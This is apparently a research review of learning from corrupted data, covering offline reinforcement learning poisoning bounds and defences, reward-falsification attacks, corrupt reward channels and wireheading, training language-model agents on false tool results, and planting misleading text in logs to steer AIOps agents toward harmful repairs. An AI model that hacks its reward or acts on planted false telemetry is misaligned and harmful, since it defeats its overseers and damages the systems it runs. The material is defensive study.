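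Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into a general bound. In the worst case, every algorithm loses an amount proportional to d · H · ε, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the attacker's share of the data. If the agent keeps a simple table, d is the number of state-action combinations. Collecting more data does not help, because the number of records the attacker can falsify grows with it. The bound holds even if the attacker can falsify only rewards and knows how the records are collected but has never seen them. Once d reaches 1/ε, the attacker can rewrite everything recorded about the rarest combination. For an attacker with 1% of the data, this happens at 100 combinations.

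Statisticians can estimate a single average from contaminated data with an error that does not grow with the number of dimensions. Offline learning is harder because it requires many separate estimates from one dataset, and the attacker can concentrate the false records on the weakest estimate.

The harm from false records depends on how well the data cover the least-covered combination of features, which ξ measures. When states and actions can be listed in a table, ξ is the share of records that the rarest state-action combination receives. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm, built on regression that tolerates outliers, and bound its loss by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the dataset grows, while the second is proportional to ε/ξ and remains however much data there is. The bound is not useful once ε exceeds ξ. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial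 Corruption* (2024) finds the same pattern for agents that first learn a model of their environment. Their unavoidable loss is proportional to the average corruption per recorded episode divided by a coverage coefficient, so halving that coefficient doubles the loss.

Real records rarely cover everything, since good doctors and drivers seldom try bad actions. The learner must then be pessimistic, subtracting a penalty from the value of any action with little data. Zhang and colleagues show that such a learner can still do nearly as well as any policy the data cover. But the bound on its loss now grows with √ε instead of ε, and √ε is 10% when ε is 1%. The learner must also know ε to set the penalty.

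They prove that every algorithm needs this knowledge. To put their argument in medical terms, suppose 900 patients received a standard drug and half recovered, while 100 received a new drug and all recovered. If the records are accurate, the new drug is much better. If an attacker may have altered a tenth of them, the new drug may have cured nobody. A learner that does well on unaltered data has to choose the new drug, so it fails badly if the new drug actually cured nobody. An agent that could act would find out by trying the new drug a few more times, but an offline agent has only the records.

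### Discounting records that look wrong

The practical methods try to find the suspect records, or at least to limit the influence of any single one. Researchers test most of these methods in roughly the same way. They falsify 30% of the records in a set of recordings of simulated robots, train an agent on the result and measure how well it does in an environment where nothing is false. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. "Random" falsification adds noise of up to one standard deviation. "Targeted" falsification uses a previously trained value network to choose the changes, except for rewards, whose sign it reverses.

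Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, first ran existing algorithms through this test. EDAC and MSG, which rely on cautious estimates from a group of value networks, were two of the strongest on clean data but lost more than 60% of their scores under random falsification. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, lost only 0.4%, but its average score was only 24. The best compromise was implicit Q-learning (IQL), which lost 31% and scored 44. IQL also copies recorded actions, but it gives more weight to an action the better it turned out compared with the average for that state. Errors in the learned values therefore change only how much weight each action gets.

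IQL coped badly with false next states. It learns the value of an action by moving its estimate towards the target r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A false s′ can put this target far from the truth, and ordinary training squares the errors, so a few wild targets can outweigh many good ones. Yang and colleagues replaced the squared error with the Huber loss:

ℓ(x) = x² / 2δ if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

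The Huber loss grows with the square of the error for small errors, but only linearly for errors larger than a threshold δ. If four records give a target of 10 and a fifth, false record gives 100, the total squared error is smallest at an estimate of 28, while the total Huber loss with δ = 1 is smallest at 10.25.

Their method, RIQL (robust IQL), also trains several value networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. The networks tend to disagree more about falsified records, so those records get lower values and the policy copies them less. IQL already took the lower of two estimates, but with false next states this repeatedly lowered the values until they diverged towards minus infinity. A quantile less extreme than the minimum avoids this. The third change rescales the observations to a common range. RIQL raised the average score from 44 to 60 under random falsification and from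 33 to 56 under targeted falsification. When all four elements were false at once, removing the Huber loss hurt performance the most.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the damage to IQL disappears as the dataset grows, if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. An attacker who always falsifies 30% of the records breaks that condition, so the theorem does not explain the test results.

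#### Predicting actions from a sequence

RIQL needs plenty of data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, used smaller datasets, keeping only 10% or 1% of the recorded episodes for some tasks. Under random falsification, RIQL then averaged 29, slightly below behaviour cloning's 31. A Decision Transformer scored 45 without any protection against false data. This is the kind of network used in language models, and it predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and the total reward still to come. It learns no value function, so errors from a false next state cannot spread through a chain of value estimates.

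Their Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three protections:

- During training, it randomly blanks out part of the network's internal representation of each input, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one feature.
- It gives each recorded action or reward the weight exp(−βδ²), where δ is the network's current error in predicting it. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 leaves 99% of the weight and an error of 2 leaves 2%.
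- When an error is far outside the usual range, it permanently replaces the recorded value with the network's prediction.

These raised the average to 58, and the weighting contributed most. RDT leaves false states unrepaired because they have too many components to predict well.

The bounds help to explain a drawback of weighting by error. A genuine record of something rare can also look like an outlier, and if an attacker has rewritten most of the records about a rare situation, the genuine ones are the outliers. The tests do not cover that case because they spread the false records more widely.

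Xu and colleagues also combined false training data with false observations after deployment. RDT's performance held steady as they increased the noise in the observations to half a standard deviation. RORL, trained on the same false records, failed on these tasks even though it was designed for noisy observations after deployment.

#### Weighting records by uncertainty

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, a method that tries to identify suspect records more directly. TRACER learns a probability distribution for the value of each action, instead of a single number. It also trains networks to predict the state, action and reward in a record from one another and from the value, so that a false element can stand out because it fits poorly with the rest. TRACER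 gives less weight to records that leave the value very uncertain. The weight is 1/exp(ℋ), where ℋ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is.

TRACER was trained without labels showing which records were false. To test whether entropy identifies the false ones, an experiment compared groups of 32 clean records with groups of 32 falsified records during training. As training went on, the falsified group had the higher average entropy increasingly often, though not steadily.

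TRACER's advantage over RIQL depends on how much of each record is false. With one falsified element, TRACER scored 61.1 to RIQL's 60.0 under random falsification, and 58.1 to 56.2 under targeted falsification. With every element open to falsification, TRACER averaged 24.5 and RIQL 20.3. That is a gain of 21%, but from a very low base, as behaviour cloning scored 16.0. Such mixed tests can also be harder than the headline share of 30% suggests. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) describes a version in which experimenters falsify states, actions and rewards in separately chosen sets of records. At 30% each, only about 34% of the records remain entirely true.

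### Whether false observations do more harm than false rewards

The table gives average scores by falsified element, first under random and then under targeted falsification. IQL, RIQL and TRACER learned from the same three robot datasets. RDT used different tasks, so its scores are comparable only with one another. In RDT's data, a false next state is the same as a false observation at the following step.

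| Falsified element | IQL | RIQL | TRACER | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 | 43.2 / 57.1 | 53.6 / 56.0 |
| Action | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 | 74.1 / 56.6 | 56.3 / 45.3 |
| Reward | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 | 70.4 / 65.0 | 63.5 / 61.5 |
| Next state | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 | 56.5 / 53.8 | – |

False observations hurt every method more than false rewards did. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because falsified observations teach the agent about situations unlike the ones it will meet. False rewards may matter less because all four methods learn largely by copying recorded actions. In IQL, RIQL and TRACER, the rewards affect only how strongly the policy copies each action. RDT uses them as an extra input and also learns to predict them.

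The comparison is not quite fair, since there is no known way to equate an amount of noise in a joint angle with a reversed reward. The targeted attack on observations was also weak. It did no more damage than random noise, and much less to RIQL, so a better attack probably exists. Targeted changes to the actions did far more damage than random ones, which makes sense for agents that imitate the actions in the records.

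*ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repair the dataset before learning starts, and its tests include robot datasets cut to 1% of their size. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies agents that keep learning after deployment, with data falsified both before and after it. Unlike the offline learner in the drug example, these agents can test a doubtful record by acting, but the attacker can also falsify the result of the test.

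*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) introduces a general offline method, DriftQL, and tests it with 20%, 30% and 40% of the recorded actions replaced with random ones. In a task where a robot arm handles a cube, DriftQL outperformed every other method tested at all three levels. In a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better than DriftQL at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%. These results cover only random actions, which appear from the table to be among the easier kinds of false data to withstand.

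### A false reward that never varies

All of these methods look for records that disagree with the rest. An attacker who falsifies a reward the same way every time creates no disagreement. People who rate a language model's answers could do this by always giving high marks to a certain kind of harmful reply.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) works out when such an attack succeeds against Q-learning. The agent minimises costs, but the argument is the same for maximising rewards. The attacker replaces the true cost c(s, a) with a false cost c̃(s, a) that is always the same for the same state and action. Q-learning then converges to a single set of values, as it would with true costs, so checking whether learning is stable doesn't reveal the attack.

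Suppose the attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy. Let J(s) be the total discounted cost of following that policy from state s, calculated with the false costs. The agent learns the attacker's policy if and only if

c̃(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) > J(s)

for every state s and every action a that the policy would not take there. In words, departing from the attacker's policy for a single step must always look more expensive than following it. Since these conditions are linear in the false costs, an attacker who knows the system can use standard software to find the smallest falsification that works.

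The same analysis gives the defender a safety margin. Changing each cost by at most δ changes each learned value by at most δ / (1 − γ). An attack therefore fails if it changes each cost by less than (1 − γ) · D, where D is the smallest change to the learned values that would produce the attacker's policy.

Huang and Zhu's example is a reservoir with three water levels and a valve that feeds a turbine. At the highest level, leaving the valve shut costs 30 because of the danger of overflow, and opening it earns 5. The attacker wants the valve to stay shut at that level. With γ = 0.8, D is 17.66, so an attack must change at least one cost by 3.53 or more to succeed. This margin is cautious. With their figures, an attacker who could falsify only the cost of keeping the valve shut at the highest level would have to change it by more than 35, from a cost of 30 to a profit of more than 5.3.

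An attacker who falsifies costs only at the highest water level can also make the agent open the valve at the lowest level, where it should be saving water. If the false costs at the highest level are high enough for every action, the agent will drain the water to avoid reaching that level, whatever the true costs are at the other levels. A defender who checks only the costs of the action that went wrong would find nothing false.

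### When the agent's own actions make the reward false

A reward can be false even without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent trained on a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. The paper also describes a hypothetical household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. In the extreme case, called *wireheading*, an agent takes control of its own reward channel.

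They model all of these as a corrupt reward Markov decision process, which is an ordinary decision process with an added corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes C(s, r) instead of the true reward r. C returns the maximum reward in the shower, whatever r is, and returns r unchanged in any uncorrupted state. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about the environment.

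Without some limit on C, an agent cannot reliably learn to do well. For any true rewards between 0 and 1 and any corruption function, there is a second world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. Since the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, it behaves the same way in both, and any increase in its true reward in one is an equal decrease in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but its observations are also consistent with the shower reward being real and the reward for baking cakes being false.

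Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to ensure that an agent performs well. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent can still lose 90% of the possible reward in the long run, even if it knows that at most two of ten risky states are corrupt and that high rewards are plentiful and easy to reach. An agent that tries to maximize true reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it, can lose just as much because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt.

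An agent that learns by acting can increase the share of its records that are false, whereas in a fixed dataset that share stays constant. The agent's actions affect what it observes next, and training drives it towards high observed rewards. If one state in a thousand falsely shows the maximum reward, the agent may end up spending all of its time in that state.

#### States that report on one another

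The agent in this model learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, it gets no evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues address this by letting the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another, which they call *decoupled* feedback. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

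If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as each state is reported on by either a state known to be safe or more than 2q states. With more than 2q reports, the majority is right because at most q can be false. The same threshold applies to false sensors.

Real sources of feedback meet these conditions to varying degrees. In the laboratory, a human can evaluate recordings of the robot's behaviour, and engineers can make sure that nothing interferes with the reports. Stories about how people behave can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mainly reveal the value of states a few steps away. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent misperceives a person's action in one state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and stays there permanently.

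The solution assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report describes. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but it does not hold for a human evaluator with a consistent blind spot, who would give the same wrong answer about a state wherever the agent is.

#### Choosing at random among good options

If no such reports are available, an agent can protect itself to some extent by not pursuing the highest reward. A *quantilising* agent explores every state, lists all those whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If few states are corrupt and many are good, it will probably pick a good one. Everitt and colleagues show that with the best threshold, its long-run regret per step is at most

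1 − (1 − √(q / |S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that seek the maximum. The protection weakens quickly, to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

Taking an occasional random action instead of the best-looking one helps an agent little if most actions lead to the corrupt state. The simple rule requires that the agent can stay in any state it likes and that high rewards are common, which is rarely true outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues describe a version for agents that have to keep moving. It chooses among policies that collect their rewards in different places, so that one corrupt state cannot make them all look good. However, it must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, which they acknowledge is impractical.

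## Training language-model agents with unreliable tools

Language-model agents get many of their facts from tools, and developers can't list in advance every way a tool might mislead them. One proposal is to train the agent with some tools that fail or return false results, and reward it for finishing the task. If trusting tools blindly makes it fail often enough, the agent should learn when to check a result, try again or use another tool.

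The idea comes from robotics, where engineers often train robots in simulators that never match the real world exactly. With *domain randomization*, they randomly vary the simulator's textures, masses, friction and sensor noise, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot trained on. Some later versions widen the range as the robot improves. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents, with badly worded text in place of sensor noise and failing tools in place of unexpected physics. Unlike friction, however, an attacker can adapt to exploit an agent's weaknesses by looking for lies outside the range it trained on.

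### How much unreliable tools hurt

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, measured how badly existing agents cope with unreliable tools and users. They identified common problems from logs of real interactions. Tools may fail outright, leave out part of the answer, return wrong facts, mislead the agent or return large amounts of irrelevant text. Users may, for example, be vague or contradict themselves. The researchers had a language model add these problems to existing tests. They tuned its instructions to lower the performance of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable, then tested 24 models without changing the instructions further.

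Accuracy fell by about a fifth on average. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, GPT-5.2 completed 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with difficult users and 61% with unreliable tools. Outright tool failures reduced accuracy the most, and incomplete or redundant results reduced it much less. Models that reason at length before acting were generally no more robust. They often treated a false result as an important clue and built an elaborate argument around it.

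### NoisyAgent

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, used similar faults for training, in a method called NoisyAgent. The agent practises in simulated services such as shops and airlines, while another language model alters some of the tool results in one of four ways:

- **Failed:** the tool returns an error instead of a result.
- **Incomplete:** the result breaks off early.
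- **Misleading:** the result contains incorrect or inconsistent information.
- **Redundant:** the result contains unnecessary details.

The simulated users can also become vague, inconsistent or long-winded, but the goal of the task stays the same. A grading model rewards the agent for completing the task, with no separate reward for noticing that a result is false.

The underlying training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. The *advantage* of that attempt is

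Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the words and tool calls of attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat those of attempts with a negative one. A limit on each update stops the model from changing too much at once. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

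NoisyAgent adds noise to some attempts at each task and calculates the mean reward μ and standard deviation σ separately for the noisy and clean attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy ones does. If all eight formed one group, every success would count as +1 and every failure as −1. With separate groups, the noisy success counts as +1.73 and each clean success as +0.58, so the noisy success influences training more than any clean one. The clean failure counts as −1.73 and each noisy failure as −0.58, so training discourages the clean failure most.

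Grouping clean and noisy attempts separately also avoids rewarding luck. If every clean attempt succeeded and every noisy one failed, training on a single group would reinforce whatever the agent did in the clean attempts, even if it had behaved the same way in both. With separate groups, all rewards within a group are equal, so the agent learns nothing from that task.

Training starts without noise. For each kind of noise, the method compares success rates on the same tasks:

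Δ = success rate without noise − success rate with noise.

Once Δ falls below 0.05, the method makes that noise more frequent or more severe and applies it to a larger share of the attempts, up to half.

#### Results

Chen, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have 8 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four runs, with and without noise from AgentNoiseBench. NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the noise.

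| Model and training | Retail, clean / noisy | Airline, clean / noisy | Telecom, clean / noisy | Food delivery, clean / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 35.3 / 24.1 | 27.0 / 23.0 | 22.6 / 21.1 | 13.8 / 11.8 |
| 8B, GSPO | 46.5 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 32.5 | 39.0 / 34.4 | 21.3 / 16.0 |
| 8B, NoisyAgent | 47.6 / 36.4 | 40.0 / 38.0 | 40.8 / 38.4 | 22.3 / 21.5 |
| 32B, no further training | 49.1 / 31.1 | 38.0 / 31.5 | 29.0 / 26.5 | 23.0 / 19.5 |
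| 32B, GSPO | 58.6 / 37.7 | 46.5 / 39.0 | 43.9 / 39.3 | 27.3 / 23.8 |
| 32B, NoisyAgent | 60.3 / 43.2 | 49.5 / 46.0 | 45.4 / 43.4 | 29.0 / 28.8 |

On the noisy retail tasks, the smaller model scored 31.8% with GSPO, its best ordinary training method, and 36.4% with NoisyAgent. The larger model scored 38.2% with its best ordinary method and 43.2% with NoisyAgent. Ordinary training made the smaller model better at retail tasks but not more robust, since it kept 68% of its clean score under noise both before and after training. With NoisyAgent, it kept 76%. On food delivery, it kept 97% with NoisyAgent and 75% with GSPO.

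NoisyAgent, which was trained with noise, scored between 0.5 and 2 points higher than the best ordinary method in every test without noise. Chen, Cai and colleagues suggest that the agent learns more general skills because noise makes the training tasks harder.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller model and the food-delivery tasks. Without any noise in training, the score on noisy tasks fell from 21.5% to 16.0%. With noise in every attempt, it fell to 13.3%, little better than the untrained model's 11.8%, and the score on clean tasks fell from 22.3% to 14.8%. The schedule mattered much less. Replacing it with fixed noise lowered the noisy-task score only to 20.0%. If each test had 400 attempts, as the scores suggest, that drop amounts to six attempts and could be chance.

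#### What the agent learned to do

A higher success rate under noise does not show that the agent learned to reject false results. Chen, Cai and colleagues do not report results for each kind of noise, and misleading results are only one kind. If misleading results affected a quarter of the noisy tasks, a gain of about 6 points on the other three quarters would account for the whole 4.6-point gain over GSPO on retail, even if the agent accepted false results as often as before.

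The trained agent's behaviour suggests it mainly learned to stay on task. In one example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders, while the shop's tools sometimes fail or output corrupted fields. Both the untrained and the trained agent find the orders and get the customer's confirmation. The untrained agent then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return, while the trained one returns both items. With tool noise, the trained agent completed 23 retail tasks that the untrained one did not. In 78% of these, the untrained agent had gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the decisive action.

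NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per noisy retail task, compared with 13.9 for the untrained model and 13.7 after GSPO. An agent that had learned to check suspicious results would probably make more calls under noise, so the lower number suggests that NoisyAgent did not learn to do this. It may have replaced pointless repeats with a few useful checks, but the study gives no direct evidence of such checks.

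### Learning not to give up

AgentRobustBench provides clearer evidence that training can teach persistence. Zhou and colleagues collected 199 tool-use problems and altered them in 22 ways, grouped by the parts of a POMDP:

- **Observations:** typing errors in the request, or reworded descriptions of tools.
- **Actions:** extra tools, some with the same name as the correct one.
- **Rewards:** misleading information about which tool is cheap or fast, which affects the agent's choice between them.
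- **Transitions:** a timeout or another error on the first tool call.

Across 21 models, changes to the observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, errors on the first call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about the tools lowered it by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples, each altered in one of the first three ways. They left out failing tools to see whether the training would carry over to them. The model's accuracy on all altered problems was 46.3%, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained on clean examples, while accuracy on clean problems stayed at about 64%. The drop in accuracy caused by failing tools shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points.

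The model trained on altered examples failed fewer of the problems with tool errors entirely because it gave up less often. The model trained on clean examples failed 808 of these problems, and in 380 of them it gave up without making another call. The model trained on altered examples failed 702 and gave up in about 240. It made a wrong second call slightly more often, about 462 times compared with 428.

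Agents resisted misleading tool information best when their training had included it. Accuracy on problems with misleading tool information was 18.8% after clean training and 23.0% after training with altered observations and actions only. When a training set of the same size also included misleading tool information, accuracy rose to 30.3%. This suggests that such training may defend poorly against an attacker who invents a new kind of lie. None of the 22 alterations was a plausible but false tool result, so the benchmark does not measure how well agents resist one.

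### Retrying, switching and stopping

When tools fail at random, an agent that retries everything can look skilful because the tool happens to recover, and a sensible agent can get no reward because it doesn't. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting at the start of each task which responses can succeed. In some tasks the original tool stays usable, so retrying can work. In others the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

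Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task. Most faults are visible errors such as timeouts. The others are silent, and leave the tool's output with missing fields, outdated values or numbers that are wrong by 10% to 25%.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 937 retail tasks. They also added a memory to the agent's instructions. For each tool and error, the memory lists an estimate of how often the agent can still complete the task, along with alternative tools and rules such as retrying at least once before switching. The estimates can improve as the agent completes more tasks.

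On 402 retail tasks kept out of training, faults lowered the untrained model's success rate from 64.3% to 20.1%. The memory alone raised it to 36.9%, training alone to 26.4%, and both together to 40.8%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the memory's written advice, which a developer can add without training. Success without faults hardly changed.

This study gives separate results for false values, unlike the NoisyAgent study. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with some of the faults.

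| Fault | Untrained | With memory | With memory and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Missing fields | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Out-of-date values | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| False numbers | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The full system gained 28.6 points on server errors but only 6.0 on false numbers. The memory made false numbers more harmful, perhaps because most of its advice concerns visible errors. Training added 10.5 points to the score with memory. This is some evidence that agents can learn to cope with false data that produces no visible error, but it comes from a single training run.

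These falsehoods are also easier to detect than an attacker's. The simulator determines separately for each call whether to corrupt the result, so an agent that repeats a call will often get a different answer and can tell that something is wrong. An attacker who controls the tool can return the same false number every time.

The agents also had little incentive to learn when to stop. The reward gave no credit for handing over an impossible task, because the underlying benchmark counts every such task as a failure. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore do not claim that their agent learned to do so. When every available source is false, however, stopping may be the only safe choice.

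### Training on the lies themselves

To teach an agent to reject false content, training can focus on it instead of mixing it with other faults. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that common post-training methods barely reduced models' adoption of false search results, so the design of the training matters.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They added up to eight reworded copies of a false claim to the search collection and left the page with the correct answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right. Ordinary reward training made this slightly worse, raising the rate for one 7-billion-parameter model from 61% to 66%.

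The false copies misled agents mostly by keeping them from finding the true page. The copies filled the top search results, and agents stopped searching as soon as a passage gave an answer. On questions they had answered correctly without the copies, agents adopted the false claim 25% to 34% of the time when they still found the true page, and 70% to 85% of the time when they did not. Filtering the retrieved pages is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to keep searching.

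EchoSpec trains agents in two stages to search article collections that may contain false claims. The agent first imitates examples in which a larger model, given hints about which articles to look for, searches past copies of a false claim. It then learns by trial and error in several versions of the collection. Some versions contain copies of the false claim and others contain copies of the true one in the same wording, so the agent can't identify the false claim by style or repetition. In another version, the page with the answer is missing and the agent should decline to answer.

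A correct answer backed by the original page earns 1, as does declining when the page is missing. Declining an answerable question earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If an agent has found the page and is right with probability p, it expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering. Answering is therefore better than declining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, which corresponds to λ = 0, so even a wild guess is worthwhile. Such training lowered one model's rate of declining to answer when the evidence was missing, from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

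Standard GRPO undermines this penalty because it divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, σ. Suppose that two of eight attempts decline an answerable question and the other six answer wrongly. The differences and σ are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels out. Declining gets an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong answer gets −0.58, whatever the size of the penalty. In a test with λ = 0.1, agents soon declined 61% to 79% of questions they could have answered. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore subtract the mean but do not divide by σ.

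With eight false copies, the trained agents adopted the false claim in 29% to 31% of cases. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than the rates of seven existing search agents. The share of searches that reached the original page nearly quadrupled, but only to 26% or 27%. The agents also resisted the false copies when using search engines that were not part of their training.

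The training also teaches the agent to trust the original source over any number of copies. In one version of the collection, the researchers edit the original page and reward the agent for giving the new answer. An attacker who can edit the original source would therefore still succeed.

#### Keeping trust in honest sources

An agent trained only on misleading information may learn to ignore helpful information too. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce correct solutions despite misleading step-by-step plans, without showing it any helpful plans. After training, misleading plans lowered its score on a set of competition mathematics problems by 6.7 points, down from 20. But helpful plans, which had raised its score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3.

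A model that ignores every plan fits such training data as well as one that ignores only the bad plans. Further training that rewarded correct answers restored half of the benefit of helpful plans, but raised the number of points lost to misleading ones to 16.7. These figures are rough because each problem is worth 3.3 points. However, a simulated shopping task also showed that the first stage of training made helpful plans less useful.

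Another approach is to reward the agent for relying on the right evidence as well as for reaching the right decision. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act for someone in dealings with others, gives a correct decision a reward of 1 if the agent's stated reasons rest on authorised evidence, but only 0.5 if they rest on manipulated evidence. A wrong decision receives −0.5 or less. Unlike a reward for task completion, this distinguishes an agent that rejects a lie from one that believes it and still succeeds. The method works only if the trainer knows which evidence is manipulated, and an agent could still learn to give acceptable reasons for a decision it reached in another way.

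### An attacker that learns too

NoisyAgent makes its noise more frequent or more severe as the agent improves, but it does not search for false observations that still mislead the agent. AgentNoiseBench tunes its noise to do harm, but it tunes only against o3 and then keeps the noise fixed. An adaptive attacker would study the trained agent and choose false observations accordingly. In simulated robots, attackers that learned this way did far more damage than fixed attacks.

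Researchers have begun to train language-model agents against more hostile opponents, though often to stop the agents from obeying hidden instructions. *ToolHazard* (2026) sets the reward to success on the user's task minus success on the attacker's task. The second term does not penalize an agent that believes a false stock level but obeys no hidden instructions.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) comes closer to using an adaptive attacker. It trains an attacking model and a defending agent together on tasks with several tool calls. The attacker places malicious content in the tasks, and its reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, so it learns the attacks that currently work against the defender. The defender is rewarded for both safety and usefulness. The same scheme could train an attacker to falsify tool results, since the attacker would be rewarded when a false result made the agent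 fail.

Such an attacker would need limits during training, since an agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Trainers could require each task to remain solvable, as AgentNoiseBench does. But a real attacker might leave the agent no way to find the truth, so the agent would also need practice on unsolvable tasks, with a reward for stopping.

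## Cleaning and labelling telemetry before the agent reads it

Even a well-trained agent sometimes accepts a false observation, so some researchers argue that its judgement should not be the main safeguard. They first identify who can write each part of the data. A computer system generates most of its own telemetry, but some entries include text that outsiders supplied. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls telemetry "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". A defender can remove the outsiders' text, mark it as untrusted, or limit what the agent can do after reading it.

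### How a stranger's text gets into the logs

Suppose a visitor to a social network tries to follow a user who does not exist. The request fails, and the server logs an error that includes the name the visitor typed, to help engineers find the problem. The log now contains text the visitor chose. Failed logins and requests for missing pages can have the same effect. Requests also carry details such as the name of the visitor's browser, which the visitor can set to anything. An attacker can therefore put text in the logs without special access, even when logging works as intended.

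This gives a stranger control over only a few fields of an entry. The system supplies the time, the error code and the name of the component that failed, and the stranger cannot edit old entries. Earlier attacks on network defenders trained by reinforcement learning assumed a much stronger attacker, who had already broken into part of the system.

Cloud services have the same weakness. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe cloud telemetry as partly written by the adversary, because providers record file names and browser details exactly as they receive them. In their system, a language-model agent investigates anyone who accesses a decoy storage folder that legitimate users have no reason to open. They point out that a decoy makes the problem worse if it accepts uploads, because an intruder can write text there and expect the defender's agent to read it.

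### A false diagnosis with a harmful repair

Companies have begun to use language-model agents to look after their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). An alert typically starts the agent, which reads the telemetry, runs diagnostic commands, and proposes a cause and a repair. An engineer may carry out the repair, or another agent may do so automatically.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether a stranger could control the agent's repair. They built a tool that sends a website requests designed to fail. These requests leave in the telemetry a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a suggested repair that would weaken the system. The volume of errors also triggers the alert that starts the agent.

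The planted text offers the agent an easy way to finish its task instead of telling it to abandon the task. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". The attack therefore relies more on false information than on an injected command, although the false information includes a recommendation.

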